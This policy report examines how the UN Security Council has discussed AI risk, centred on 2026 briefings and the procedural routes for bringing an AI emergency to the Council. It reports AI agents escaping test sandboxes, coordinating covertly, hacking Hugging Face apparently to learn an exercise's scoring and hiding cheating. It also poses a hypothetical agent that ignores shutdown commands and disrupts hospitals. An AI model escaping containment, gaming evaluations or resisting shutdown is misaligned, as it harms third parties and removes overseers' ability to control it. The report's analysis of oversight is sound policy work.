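| Humans losing control of AI in general, apart from weapons | 3 |

The three countries in the last row are South Korea, China and Russia, and including them takes a generous reading of their statements. South Korea's Lee warned of a "dystopian future" if AI escaped human control, but the harms he expected were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, all of which are carried out by people. China's representative, Ma Zhaoxu, said that AI must remain under human control, then turned to autonomous weapons in the same sentence.

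Russia, the member least willing to discuss AI in the Council, came closest to describing the danger. Its representative said that a race to outpace rivals with "a still unknown and uncontrolled technology", without matching efforts on safety, could pose an existential risk, as the arms race had. He was criticising geopolitical competition more than explaining how a system might escape its developers' control. Even so, many AI researchers would recognise the argument that competition leaves too little time for safety.

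Other members touched on the subject but focused on other concerns. The British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that superintelligence was on the horizon, able to "operate, coordinate and act on our behalf". He took for granted that it would act on humanity's behalf. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, agreed that AI was an existential threat as well as an opportunity, but called it neither artificial nor intelligent, because it hallucinates. She feared that a system prone to such errors would be connected to weapons.

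No state that spoke that afternoon took up Bengio's proposal for red lines or his request for verification technology. Panama's foreign minister came closest, calling on the Council to promote independent auditing of AI systems and arguing that the private companies developing them could no longer escape public scrutiny.

Ministers mostly read speeches prepared in advance, so the count reflects their governments' existing priorities more than their reactions to Bengio's briefing. Most had good reasons for those priorities. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that in that year's fighting with India, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions and nuclear-capable missiles against another. Guyana reported that parties to conflicts were using AI to evade the Council's sanctions. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, noted that Africa has 18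 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. These governments already faced such problems, whereas loss of control was still a prediction. It became one of the main topics of a Council meeting only a year later, when executives from three leading AI companies briefed members, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

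### Which members want AI in the Council

The permanent members' positions can't be predicted from their usual alliances. In September 2025 the United Kingdom, which had first brought AI to the Council, called for new safeguards and for international law to govern responsible use. France saw a specific role for the Council, as long as it was consistent with other UN work and limited to conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding. These limits are fairly narrow, and a commercial AI system that went out of control in peacetime would fit only loosely within them.

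China was in some ways more supportive. Ma called the Council's role in advancing AI governance and managing non-traditional security risks "indispensable". The tasks he had in mind included exploring the use of AI in peacekeeping and responding to its misuse by terrorists and criminals. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security and to putting up technological barriers, fairly clearly a complaint about American restrictions on Chinese access to technology. China could probably support Council constraints on terrorists much more easily than constraints on Chinese laboratories.

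Russia gave two reasons for keeping AI out of the Council. It did not see how such a general topic fitted the Council's mandate, and it thought that a body of fifteen with too many Western members could impose rules written by the countries already ahead in AI. For example, it preferred to handle cyberattacks involving AI through the UN's new mechanism on digital security, where all countries can take part equally in decisions. It also welcomed the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. The first reason is in some tension with the presidential statement Russia had accepted eleven months earlier, although a diplomat could reply that the statement covers only developments that affect peace. The second reason is harder to dismiss, and is a version of the old objection to fifteen governments deciding for everyone.

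The United States changed its position more than any other permanent member. Under President Biden, it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023 and led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which all 193 member states accepted in March 2024. It also convened a Council meeting on AI in December 2024 and sent its secretary of state to preside. In September 2025, under President Trump, Michael Kratsios of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy spoke at the Korean debate and rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations press summary. He mentioned neither the declaration nor the resolution. He described a programme to export American AI and urged the other members to pursue prosperity and security through "dealmaking and diplomacy".

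Both American administrations treated AI as a matter of national security and warned about its use for political repression. Kratsios also conceded that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and create instability. He didn't argue that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI, but he objected to any international body controlling it. This objection differs from Russia's, which could in principle be met by moving the work to a forum of all states. The United States, as Kratsios described its position, would refuse a controlling authority there too.

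Most elected members favoured a Council role on AI. Slovenia went furthest, asking the Secretary-General for regular briefings and offering to consider concrete Council action. Somalia wanted regular monitoring of AI threats and investment in early-warning systems. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the Council to meet the challenges of AI as it had once met those of nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. Sierra Leone supported a Council role that complemented the work of the rest of the UN. Pakistan and Algeria spoke at length about AI governance but proposed no specific role for the Council.

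Some of the more ambitious ideas came from states without a vote. Morocco suggested following the example of Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Poland thought the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and then enforce them. On the second day, according to Security Council Report, Singapore suggested the Council could coordinate the response to situations that AI had made worse. Singapore's suggestion could cover a loss of control over AI, but Morocco's, as stated, would not, because it concerned AI in the wrong hands.

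### What the debates left behind

The meetings produced no decisions, so the best case for them is that what states say in them can slowly become law. New York University's Center on International Cooperation makes this case in *Aware but Unwired*, though it judges the Council institutionally unprepared for AI's risks and opportunities. Customary international law binds states without a treaty. It arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The Center argues that repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates, General Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's reports helps to build both this practice and this belief, and makes some positions harder to defend.

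This is plausible for weapons, though slow. Many speakers in September 2025 wanted a person to decide on the use of lethal force, and a government that handed such decisions to a machine would go against a long record of statements, perhaps including its own. The benefit for loss of control is much smaller, because hardly any government used "human control" to mean that developers can correct or stop their systems. Custom also requires conduct, and the Council's members had shown no common practice in supervising frontier developers.

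Slovenia joined France, Denmark and Greece in a statement on AI and international peace and security on 31 December 2025, its last day as a Council member. According to Security Council Report, the four governments recognised AI's potential and the risks of using it irresponsibly, and warned that misuse could aggravate existing conflicts and create new threats. They added that the speed of AI's development and deployment could both help and hinder the Council's work. They urged Council members and others to work together to "anticipate, assess and address" emerging risks.

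The joint statement has no legal force, and France was the only permanent member among the four governments behind it. Its stated concerns are irresponsible use and misuse, so it could cover loss of control only under "emerging risks". But the four governments were able to restore the idea of anticipation, which the full Council had removed from its own text fourteen months earlier, because they did not need the other eleven members to agree.

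## The Council's 2026 meetings and the turn to loss of control

Until the summer of 2026, when scientists warned the Security Council about loss of control, most governments there responded by talking about other subjects. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. France, which held the Council presidency that September, called a meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI and invited the chief executives of both companies to brief the Council.

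### The summer's incidents

The attack that drew the most attention ran from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

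In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot later wrote that the agents had gone in to steal the answers to their exercise, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the exercise.

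Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

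All of these systems acted against their developers' intentions, which is half of what loss of control means. The other half is that the developers can't correct or stop them, and that is harder to establish here. The attack on Hugging Face went on for five days, but failing to notice that agents are misbehaving is different from being unable to stop them. In Anthropic's cases, a human mistake had let the systems reach the internet. The incidents probably fall short of full loss of control, but they gave governments actual events to discuss, whereas Bengio could offer only a forecast in 2025.

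### Why France took the matter to the Council

On 2 September, at the start of France's presidency, Council members held an informal interactive dialogue, a private format that leaves no official record. They discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to the Center on International Cooperation's paper *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*.

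Nine days later the Council marked 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a meeting on terrorism, where militants' use of AI and drones was a main topic. Global Issues reported that members were about to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after tense talks partly about language on new technology. Members had difficulty agreeing on that language even though terrorists were a common enemy.

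Barrot chaired the meeting on safety that followed on 23 September. France had chosen a ministerial briefing, and three of the four briefers ran AI companies. South Korea's meeting a year earlier had been an open debate, with Guterres and two academics as its planned briefers, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

France also argued at the meeting that AI makes dual-use knowledge, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) presents this as the rationale for bringing AI within the Council's remit. The argument concerns misuse, and it would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted.

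Barrot's reasoning in October was closer to loss of control. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article in *Le Grand Continent*, he wrote that the summer's incidents showed AI models acting outside the limits their designers had planned, and that this made the models a real threat. France had judged the risk serious enough for the Council to take it up. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

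These arguments lead to different remedies. If the danger is that AI spreads dangerous knowledge, the Council can use familiar methods, such as controls on materials and sanctions on the people who seek them. If the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, the remedy has to include duties on those developers. Governments will find such duties much harder to accept, especially for their own companies.

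### What the briefers asked for

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. He had given the Council much the same list in 2025. This time he added that agents had broken out of their test environments, attacked other computers together and altered their answers so that nobody would notice the cheating. According to Stanciuc, he told members that a person who did such things would be a criminal. Not every incident that summer involved hiding evidence, since Anthropic found no concealment in its four, but the rest of his description was fair.

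Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. He distinguished misuse from loss of control, which he thought could happen if capabilities accelerated beyond what developers could manage. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, was more worried about unequal access to powerful AI. He described an "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a handful of companies or countries and all the others.

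Their main proposals, as Xinhua and Stanciuc reported them, overlapped in places:

| Briefer | Reporting of incidents | Standards and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism | Licensing of frontier AI; international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and classification; secure channels for sharing new threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
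| Amodei | Notification of incidents significant to global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests for loss of control and misuse |
| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces | Global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; more use of open-source tools |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, and their case gained support that day when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The breach dated from June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A close American ally had waited about three months to hear about the breach from OpenAI, whose chief executive was now recommending rapid reporting.

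A reporting system would still need a threshold. Amodei's threshold was significance to global security, and one agent's access to a database of health statistics might well fall below it. But a company or government that reported only grave events could miss a pattern of small ones, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects most losses of control to happen through such patterns. Most of the other proposals would first need Bengio's common definition.

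The briefers also differed over who should decide whether a system is safe enough. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. Under a licensing regime like the one Bengio called for, a public authority would normally judge this evidence before letting a developer proceed. Without such an authority, a company would promise to follow Altman's principle and then judge for itself whether it had done so. Barrot pointed out in October that the summer's incidents had happened despite the companies' promises to make their models more secure.

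Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons would probably be the easiest of these measures to agree on. He offered it as an example of a narrow agreement that all countries could support, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons. The ban would not help with a system that its developer cannot stop, but his other proposals would, particularly evaluation systems that let states assess frontier models and check that others are keeping their commitments. These systems are close to the verification technology that Bengio asked for in 2025.

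Delangue wanted much more openness than most people who worry about loss of control. He argued that companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely to themselves, and he asked them to share agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent has done. Traces would help defenders recognise an attack, as his own company had just had to do. His case for open-source AI is harder to reconcile with control, because once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it or be sure of switching off every copy. His company also makes money from open models. But the agents that attacked it had come from a closed evaluation at another company, so secrecy does not guarantee control either.

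### Fear and science fiction

Delangue also warned the Council that describing AI in human terms, or with images from science fiction, can increase public fear, and said that such stories should not drive decisions about the technology. His host, Barrot, had compared the current state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

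The warning was reasonable, because HAL is a single machine that decides to kill people, whereas METR found hundreds of agents apparently trying to learn how a test worked. That behavior is more mundane and calls for different precautions, such as better isolation and closer monitoring. It is still alarming, and Delangue did not play it down, telling the Council that the attack on his company showed the need for stronger global standards.

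Bengio acknowledged that many people hold a related suspicion, that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt to make their products look powerful. He replied that the agents' behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it. By then the evidence included METR's investigation, Hugging Face's record of the attack, and a brief from the Scientific Panel. This evidence establishes that the agents behaved this way, but it is much less informative about how likely a catastrophe is. Bengio's statement that the dangers were "real and imminent" went further than the incidents alone could support.

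### How the members answered

AI was unusually prominent at the UN that week. Speakers raised it in 128 of 194 General Assembly statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. All five permanent members of the Security Council discussed AI safety, disagreeing mainly about who should make the rules.

The United States opposed new international controls, as it had in 2025. Michael Kratsios, again its speaker, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new structure of global governance. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position leaves the Council little room to act, because Washington could regard even a statement encouraging further talks as a step toward global governance. The US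 government was open to some cooperation and had just discussed a notification mechanism for AI incidents with China, but those talks were bilateral.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, drew the opposite conclusion from the same briefings, saying the executives were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world". He announced that the United Kingdom would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20, a group of major economies, includes the United States, China and Russia. The United Kingdom had called the Council's first meeting on AI three years earlier, but it was taking its most concrete plan to the G20.

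China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported shared global governance. Much of his speech, as reported in the press, was about who gets to build and use AI. He warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony". He called on countries to promote open-source models, which is China's own approach. He also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). That position could support checks on frontier developers, but it is much easier to endorse oversight in general than to let foreigners inspect a Chinese laboratory.

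Russia put human control over AI first among the ways to reduce risk. Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, for Xinhua's Chinese service, that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls. He also said that international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. In practice this is close to the American position, since both would let the state that hosts a laboratory set the rules for it. Many of the leading laboratories are American, so Russia's approach would give Washington most of the decisions, even though Russia complains of Western rule-making.

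France went the furthest. Barrot said AI development must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and he urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. A year earlier, France had asked for only a narrow Council role.

Among the elected members, Liberia made a broad claim for the Council's authority. Its ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, said that any technology affecting war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He urged the Council not to wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence, and warned against both too much regulation and too little. His reference to sovereignty is useful because an AI agent that enters another government's database, as one had in Australia, arguably interferes with that government's sovereignty even if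 nobody intended it to.

France and the United Kingdom have changed their positions most since 2025. Britain moved from David Lammy's confidence in superintelligence that year to Miliband's warning. The United States and China, which host most of the leading frontier developers, have shifted little, so Council support for controls has grown mainly among states that would have to persuade others to apply them.

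### Did the Council give the companies a platform?

The way France arranged the meeting is open to a serious objection. Two of the briefers led companies whose systems had just broken into other organisations' computers. Appearing before the Council let them present themselves as responsible leaders of the search for a solution and recommend rules that suited them. Common testing standards, however sensible, are easier for a large company to meet than for a small rival. Amodei used part of his time to describe a molecular discovery that Anthropic had announced, which he said could be useful in gene therapy. No Chinese developer briefed the Council, so members heard about a global race from only one side.

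Barrot answered that he had summoned the executives because of the incidents. The companies also hold most of the evidence about what their models do, and the Council has no inspectors to get it independently. People from Anthropic and Meta had briefed the Council before, but in 2026 the executives had to share the meeting with a company their industry had harmed and one of their harshest critics. Bengio told the ambassadors that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He also rejected their claim that competition leaves them no choice, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies, which claim they would slow down if they could, are able to do so.

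Hearing a company ask for limits on its own products also has some value. According to Reuters, Altman told members that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Governments can cite that statement when OpenAI opposes a rule.

On balance, inviting the executives was defensible, but "summoned" is too strong a word. The Council's rules of procedure let it invite people to supply information, and an executive of a private company can decline. A briefing also differs from a parliamentary hearing, where members can press a witness for an answer. The meeting might have been more useful if Council members had asked OpenAI, for instance, why Australia had waited until September, or asked both companies to hand over the logs to someone who could read them.

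### From the Council to Paris and back to drones

The Associated Press and Xinhua both covered the meeting at length, but neither mentioned a resolution, presidential statement or request to the Secretary-General. A presidential statement would have needed the agreement of the United States, and Kratsios had made that unlikely. Daniel Forti, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, a think tank, fairly described the UN's position when he said that it was not steering the worldwide debate about AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

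Barrot was more optimistic. In his October article, he described the meeting as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time but was irreversible. The Council's procedures did not make the effort irreversible, since the next president could choose other subjects, but France could continue it elsewhere.

It did so on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

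The promise of shared alerts meets a request that all four briefers had made in New York, and it came within seven weeks, which is fast for diplomacy. France managed this by working with willing participants, including two of the companies whose systems had caused the summer's incidents. The drawback was that signing was voluntary and the governments of the two leading AI powers stayed out. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves it unclear who decides when outsiders should test a model. If the companies decide, the Call adds little to the promises they had made before the summer.

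The Council took a modest step on 18 November, when a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time. The Center on International Cooperation had listed the lack of structured access to technical expertise as the first of five gaps in the Council's ability to deal with AI. It also judged that the permanent members did not agree enough to create a formal subsidiary body or a new agenda item. An informal group is a sensible way around that obstacle. It could let members discuss the next incident with technical experts. But it covers technology in general, and drones and cyberattacks may leave little time for frontier AI.

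The Council returned to AI on 24 November in an open debate on emerging technologies and conflict, where even Guterres did not list loss of control among the risks. UN News's key facts for the debate, published by Global Issues, covered autonomous weapons, the technology gap in peace operations and the Council's recognition in 2021 that technology could be a "force multiplier" for peacekeepers. The introduction mentioned drones, disinformation and AI that helps choose targets. These were largely the subjects of the 2025 debate, and they did not include the summer's incidents.

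Drones were killing people that autumn, and any Council president would have had good reason to hold a debate on them. The change of subject does not mean that governments had forgotten September, but it shows how much attention to loss of control still depended on which government held the presidency. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of his own parliament that nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

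## How an AI emergency could be brought to the Council: Article 99 and the routes open to states

The governments that called the Council's meetings on AI planned them in advance. In an emergency, someone would have to bring it to the Council within days or hours. States have four ways to do this, and the Secretary-General has a fifth, Article 99.

### A hypothetical emergency

In a hypothetical case, a company in a permanent member state (the host state) has built an AI agent system that manages computer networks. Copies running on rented servers in four other countries are locking hospital staff there out of patient records. The company has sent shutdown commands and cancelled the system's passwords, but the copies keep running. One of the four countries is an elected member of the Council. The other three have no seat, and one of them suspects that the host state's military is behind the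 disruption.

This is a loss of control. The server operators and national cybersecurity agencies would respond first, because they can disconnect machines much faster than diplomats can meet. The Council would be more useful for problems between governments. Its members could press the host state to make the company share its logs, and try to stop the suspicious government from retaliating against an attack that nobody had ordered.

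### Getting a formal meeting

The Council's rules of procedure appear to make it easy to bring an emergency before it. Under Rule 2 (United Nations, *Chapter I*), the president "shall" call a meeting when any Council member requests one. Rule 3 requires the same when a state brings a dispute or situation to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter, when the General Assembly refers a question to it, or when the Secretary-General uses Article 99.

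In practice these rules only guarantee that the president will open a meeting. As Sievers and Daws explain in *Two procedural votes on the agenda during March 2024* (2024), any member can then object, and the Council votes on whether to adopt the agenda. The agenda needs nine votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In March 2024 Russia asked for a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Only Algeria and China voted with it, the other twelve members abstained, and the meeting ended after a few statements. Russia tried again three days later under a different agenda item and got six votes.

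Permanent members have lost such votes. In December 2014, ten members requested a meeting on human rights in North Korea. China objected that the Council was not the place for human rights, and it and Russia voted against the agenda, which passed with eleven votes (Sievers and Daws, *Procedural vote on new DPRK agenda item*, 2015). The host state in the hypothetical case could make a similar objection about AI. To stop the meeting, it would need six other members not to vote in favour, which would be difficult while hospitals were failing in four countries.

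The title of the agenda item matters too. In 2018 Russia proposed one that included the words "Violation of the borders of the Russian Federation". Members rejected it because, by long practice, an agenda item should not prejudge the problem. They then met on the same events under another title. A state worried about runaway AI should therefore leave the host state and the company out of the title. It could use "Maintenance of international peace and security", the heading for the Council's earlier AI meetings.

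The wording of a request also affects how soon the Council meets. By convention, it meets within about two days if the request is "urgent" and within about one day if it is "immediate", although members have not always kept to this. The ten members who wrote about North Korea used neither word and waited eleven working days for a meeting.

| Route | Basis | Votes needed | Likely speed | How opponents can block it |
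|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from any UN member state | Article 35 and Rule 3 | None to send it; nine for the agenda if a member objects | About two days if the letter asks for an urgent meeting | Seven members withhold their votes on the agenda |
| Request by a Council member | Rule 2 | Nine, if another member objects | One or two days | The same |
| "Any other business" | Council practice | None | The next closed consultations | No formal way, but members can refuse to engage or to act |
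| Informal meeting | Council practice | None | Days to weeks | Members can stay away |
| The Secretary-General's letter | Article 99 and Rule 3 | None to send it; nine for the agenda if a member objects | Within two days in the 1960 and 2023 cases | Seven members withhold their votes on the agenda |

These votes concern only whether the Council will meet. A resolution would still face the veto.

### A letter under Article 35

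Any of the three affected countries without a Council seat could write to the Council under Article 35. The article covers situations that might lead to international friction as well as disputes, so the letter would not have to accuse anyone.

Calling the emergency a dispute would trigger the rule that a party to a dispute abstains from voting on recommendations, but according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook*, no member has abstained on this ground since 1960. "Situation" is probably the better word, because it is easier for the host state to accept and losing the abstention rule matters very little.

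States already write to the Council about cyberattacks fairly often. In September 2022, Albania reported that it had cut diplomatic relations with Iran over a "heavy cyberattack" on its government's systems, which Iran denied carrying out. Security Council Report finds that states sending such letters have generally not asked the Council to meet, and that few invoke Article 39, the first step towards binding measures. Without a request for a meeting, a letter puts the complaint on record but gives the Council no particular reason to act.

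Poland had no Council seat in September 2025, when it reported that Russian drones had entered its airspace during the night of 9 September and asked for a meeting. The Council held an emergency briefing on 12 September, two days after Poland's letter, although Russia called the allegations baseless. This is encouraging for the three countries in the hypothetical case, because the Council quickly heard a non-member's complaint even though it implicated a permanent member.

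### A request by a Council member: Lebanon in 2024

A country without a seat on the Council has a better chance of getting a meeting if a member will act for it. On 17 and 18 September 2024, thousands of pagers and two-way radios belonging to Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon. The health ministry's figures, given in Security Council Report's *The Middle East, including the Palestinian Question* (2024), add up to 37 dead and more than 2,900 injured. Lebanon asked for an emergency meeting, and Algeria, then an elected member, took the request to the Council. The Council's presidency announced the meeting on 18 September, according to LBCI's *UN Security Council to meet Friday on Lebanon pager blasts* (2024), and members met two days later.

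Lebanon described the explosions as a cyberattack, and several Council members discussed the physical harm that malicious use of digital technology can cause. Many observers attributed the attack to Israel, which had not taken responsibility, and the Council met without waiting for official confirmation of who was responsible. A government reporting an AI emergency could likewise ask for a meeting before knowing why the system was misbehaving or whether someone had instructed it to.

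The Council already had a Middle East item on its agenda, and a war was under way nearby, so the connection to peace and security needed little explanation. Neither would be true of the hypothetical emergency. But an elected Council member would be among the victims, and it could request a meeting under Rule 2 without having to find a sponsor.

The quick meeting did not calm the conflict. At a later Council meeting, a speaker said hostilities had "escalated dramatically" since 20 September, according to a United Nations record.

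Russia is usually wary of discussing digital security in the Council, but at the Lebanon meeting it encouraged Lebanon to use the UN's directory of government contacts for digital incidents to find out what had happened and reduce the risk of escalation. By January 2026, 121 states had named a contact. In the hypothetical case, the suspicious government should first call the host state's contact. The contact may know only what the company has admitted, but even a prompt denial of military involvement would be useful.

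### Closed talks: Georgia in 2020

The Council's rules of procedure apply only to formal meetings, so governments can avoid an agenda vote by choosing a less formal setting. The quickest option is "any other business", a slot in the Council's closed consultations where a member or a UN official can raise a matter that is not on the agenda.

In October 2019, a large cyberattack hit Georgia's government institutions, courts, media and businesses. Georgia wrote to the Council on 21 February 2020 without formally requesting a meeting, then approached some members informally. Members apparently considered an open briefing but settled on a closed discussion, partly because of the scale of the incident and partly because some had reservations about meeting in public. The discussion took place on 5 March, more than four months after the attack.

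The discussion had no formal outcome. Afterwards, Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, and Russia replied that nobody had produced any evidence. Georgia got public support from three Council members, which was probably about the most it could expect with Russia holding a veto. The accusation and the denial both came after the event, too late to stop it.

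For a continuing emergency, "any other business" would be more useful, because the host state could admit privately that its company had lost control, which it might never do in public. The affected member should request a formal meeting at the same time, because other members could otherwise treat the private conversation as a sufficient response.

Members could also hold a private informal interactive dialogue or an Arria-formula meeting. An Arria-formula meeting would suit the company's engineers and the hospitals' managers, who could tell all the members together what had happened. Opponents cannot vote to prevent the meeting, but they can stay away. Such meetings usually take too long to arrange for the first days of a crisis, so this one would be better for working out afterwards how the system had escaped.

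### What Article 99 allows

Under Article 99, the Secretary-General "may" bring to the Council "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. This wording allows a lot of discretion, because the Secretary-General has no duty to notify the Council and needs only an opinion that a threat is possible, not proof that one exists. "Any matter" is also broader than the disputes and situations in Article 35, and can easily cover an AI system acting on nobody's orders.

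The Article 99 power was new in 1945. The Secretary-General of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could summon its Council only when a member state asked. The commission that prepared the UN's first sessions called Article 99 "a quite special right" and said it went beyond any power previously held by the head of an international organisation (Puente Egido, 1959). Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, regarded it as the article that gave an administrative official an explicit political responsibility, according to a quotation in Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019).

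A Secretary-General can hardly form an opinion without information. In a 1961 lecture at Oxford, Hammarskjöld argued that Article 99 therefore implies broad discretion to make inquiries and conduct informal diplomacy. Boutros Boutros-Ghali reasoned similarly in his 1992 report *An Agenda for Peace*, which asked for more fact-finding to help the Secretary-General meet his responsibilities under the article.

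This implied power gives the Secretary-General no right to enter a state's territory. The General Assembly's 1991 declaration on fact-finding defines the term broadly, as any activity designed to get detailed knowledge of the relevant facts, but requires a state's consent before the UN sends a mission there. In the hypothetical case, the Secretary-General could telephone the company's chief executive, ask the four governments for technical records and send experts to any country that agreed to receive them, but he could not send anyone into the company's offices if the host state refused.

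### Congo, Tehran and Gaza

Secretaries-General have seldom used Article 99, and sources disagree on when. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) lists only three formal cases before Gaza: Congo in 1960, Iran in 1979 and Lebanon in 1989. The New Arab's *Can invoking UN's Article 99 end Israel's war* leaves out Iran and adds Korea, Tunisia, East Pakistan and an earlier crisis in Lebanon. The lists differ partly because a Secretary-General can use the article's language without citing its number, or bring a crisis to the Council without doing either.

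On 13 July 1960, as Congo fell into violence shortly after independence, Hammarskjöld requested an urgent Council meeting in words that closely followed Article 99. The next day the Council authorised a military operation to assist the Congolese government. The force eventually had 20,000 troops but struggled to keep order as the country became part of the Cold War, according to The National (2023). This remains the best example of a fast Council response, but it depended on circumstances that an AI emergency might lack. The Congolese government had asked for UN help, and no permanent member vetoed the operation.

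Kurt Waldheim invoked Article 99 in November 1979, three weeks after Iranian students seized the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The Council unanimously called for their release on 4 December. Iran did not comply, the Soviet Union vetoed sanctions in January 1980, and the last hostages did not go home until January 1981. Support from the United States, the most powerful country involved, helped Waldheim's letter produce a unanimous resolution but could not make Iran obey it.

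Guterres invoked Article 99 over Gaza on 6 December 2023, for the first time since he took office in 2017 (United Nations, *Letter from the Secretary-General to the President of the Security Council*, 2023). He asked for a humanitarian ceasefire. The Council met on 8 December and voted on a draft resolution from the United Arab Emirates, which had gathered at least 97 co-sponsors within 24 hours. Thirteen members voted for it, the United Kingdom abstained and the United States vetoed it (United Nations, 2023). The American representative said that the negotiations had been rushed and that the text did not condemn Hamas.

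The letter still had some effect. The vetoed draft was presented as "acting upon" it, and four days after the veto the General Assembly demanded a ceasefire, with 153 votes in favour. But the Assembly could not make that demand binding, and the war continued.

In all three cases Article 99 led to a meeting, and what happened next depended on the permanent members and the parties. The hypothetical emergency could resemble the Congo case if the host state were frightened by what its company had built and wanted help. It would be closer to the Gaza case if the host state saw the Secretary-General's letter as an attack on its AI industry.

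### What evidence a letter would need

Article 99 sets no standard of proof, but a Secretary-General who wants governments to act has to give them evidence they can check. The United Nations' *Letter dated 6 December 2023 from the Secretary-General* (2023), about Gaza, is a good model. In it, Guterres wrote that only 14 of Gaza's 36 hospitals were even partly functional, that more than 1.1 million people were sheltering in facilities of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and that at least 130 of the agency's staff had died. He also predicted that public order would soon break down completely. UN staff in Gaza could see much of this for themselves, but the UN has nobody inside an AI company.

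In the hypothetical emergency, the harm would be easiest to establish, because health ministries could report within hours how many hospitals had lost their records. Proving that the same system was responsible in all four countries would take longer and would probably require data from the server operators. The hardest claim to prove would be that the developer could not stop the system. The developer would know best, but it would have legal and commercial reasons to say that the situation was nearly under control.

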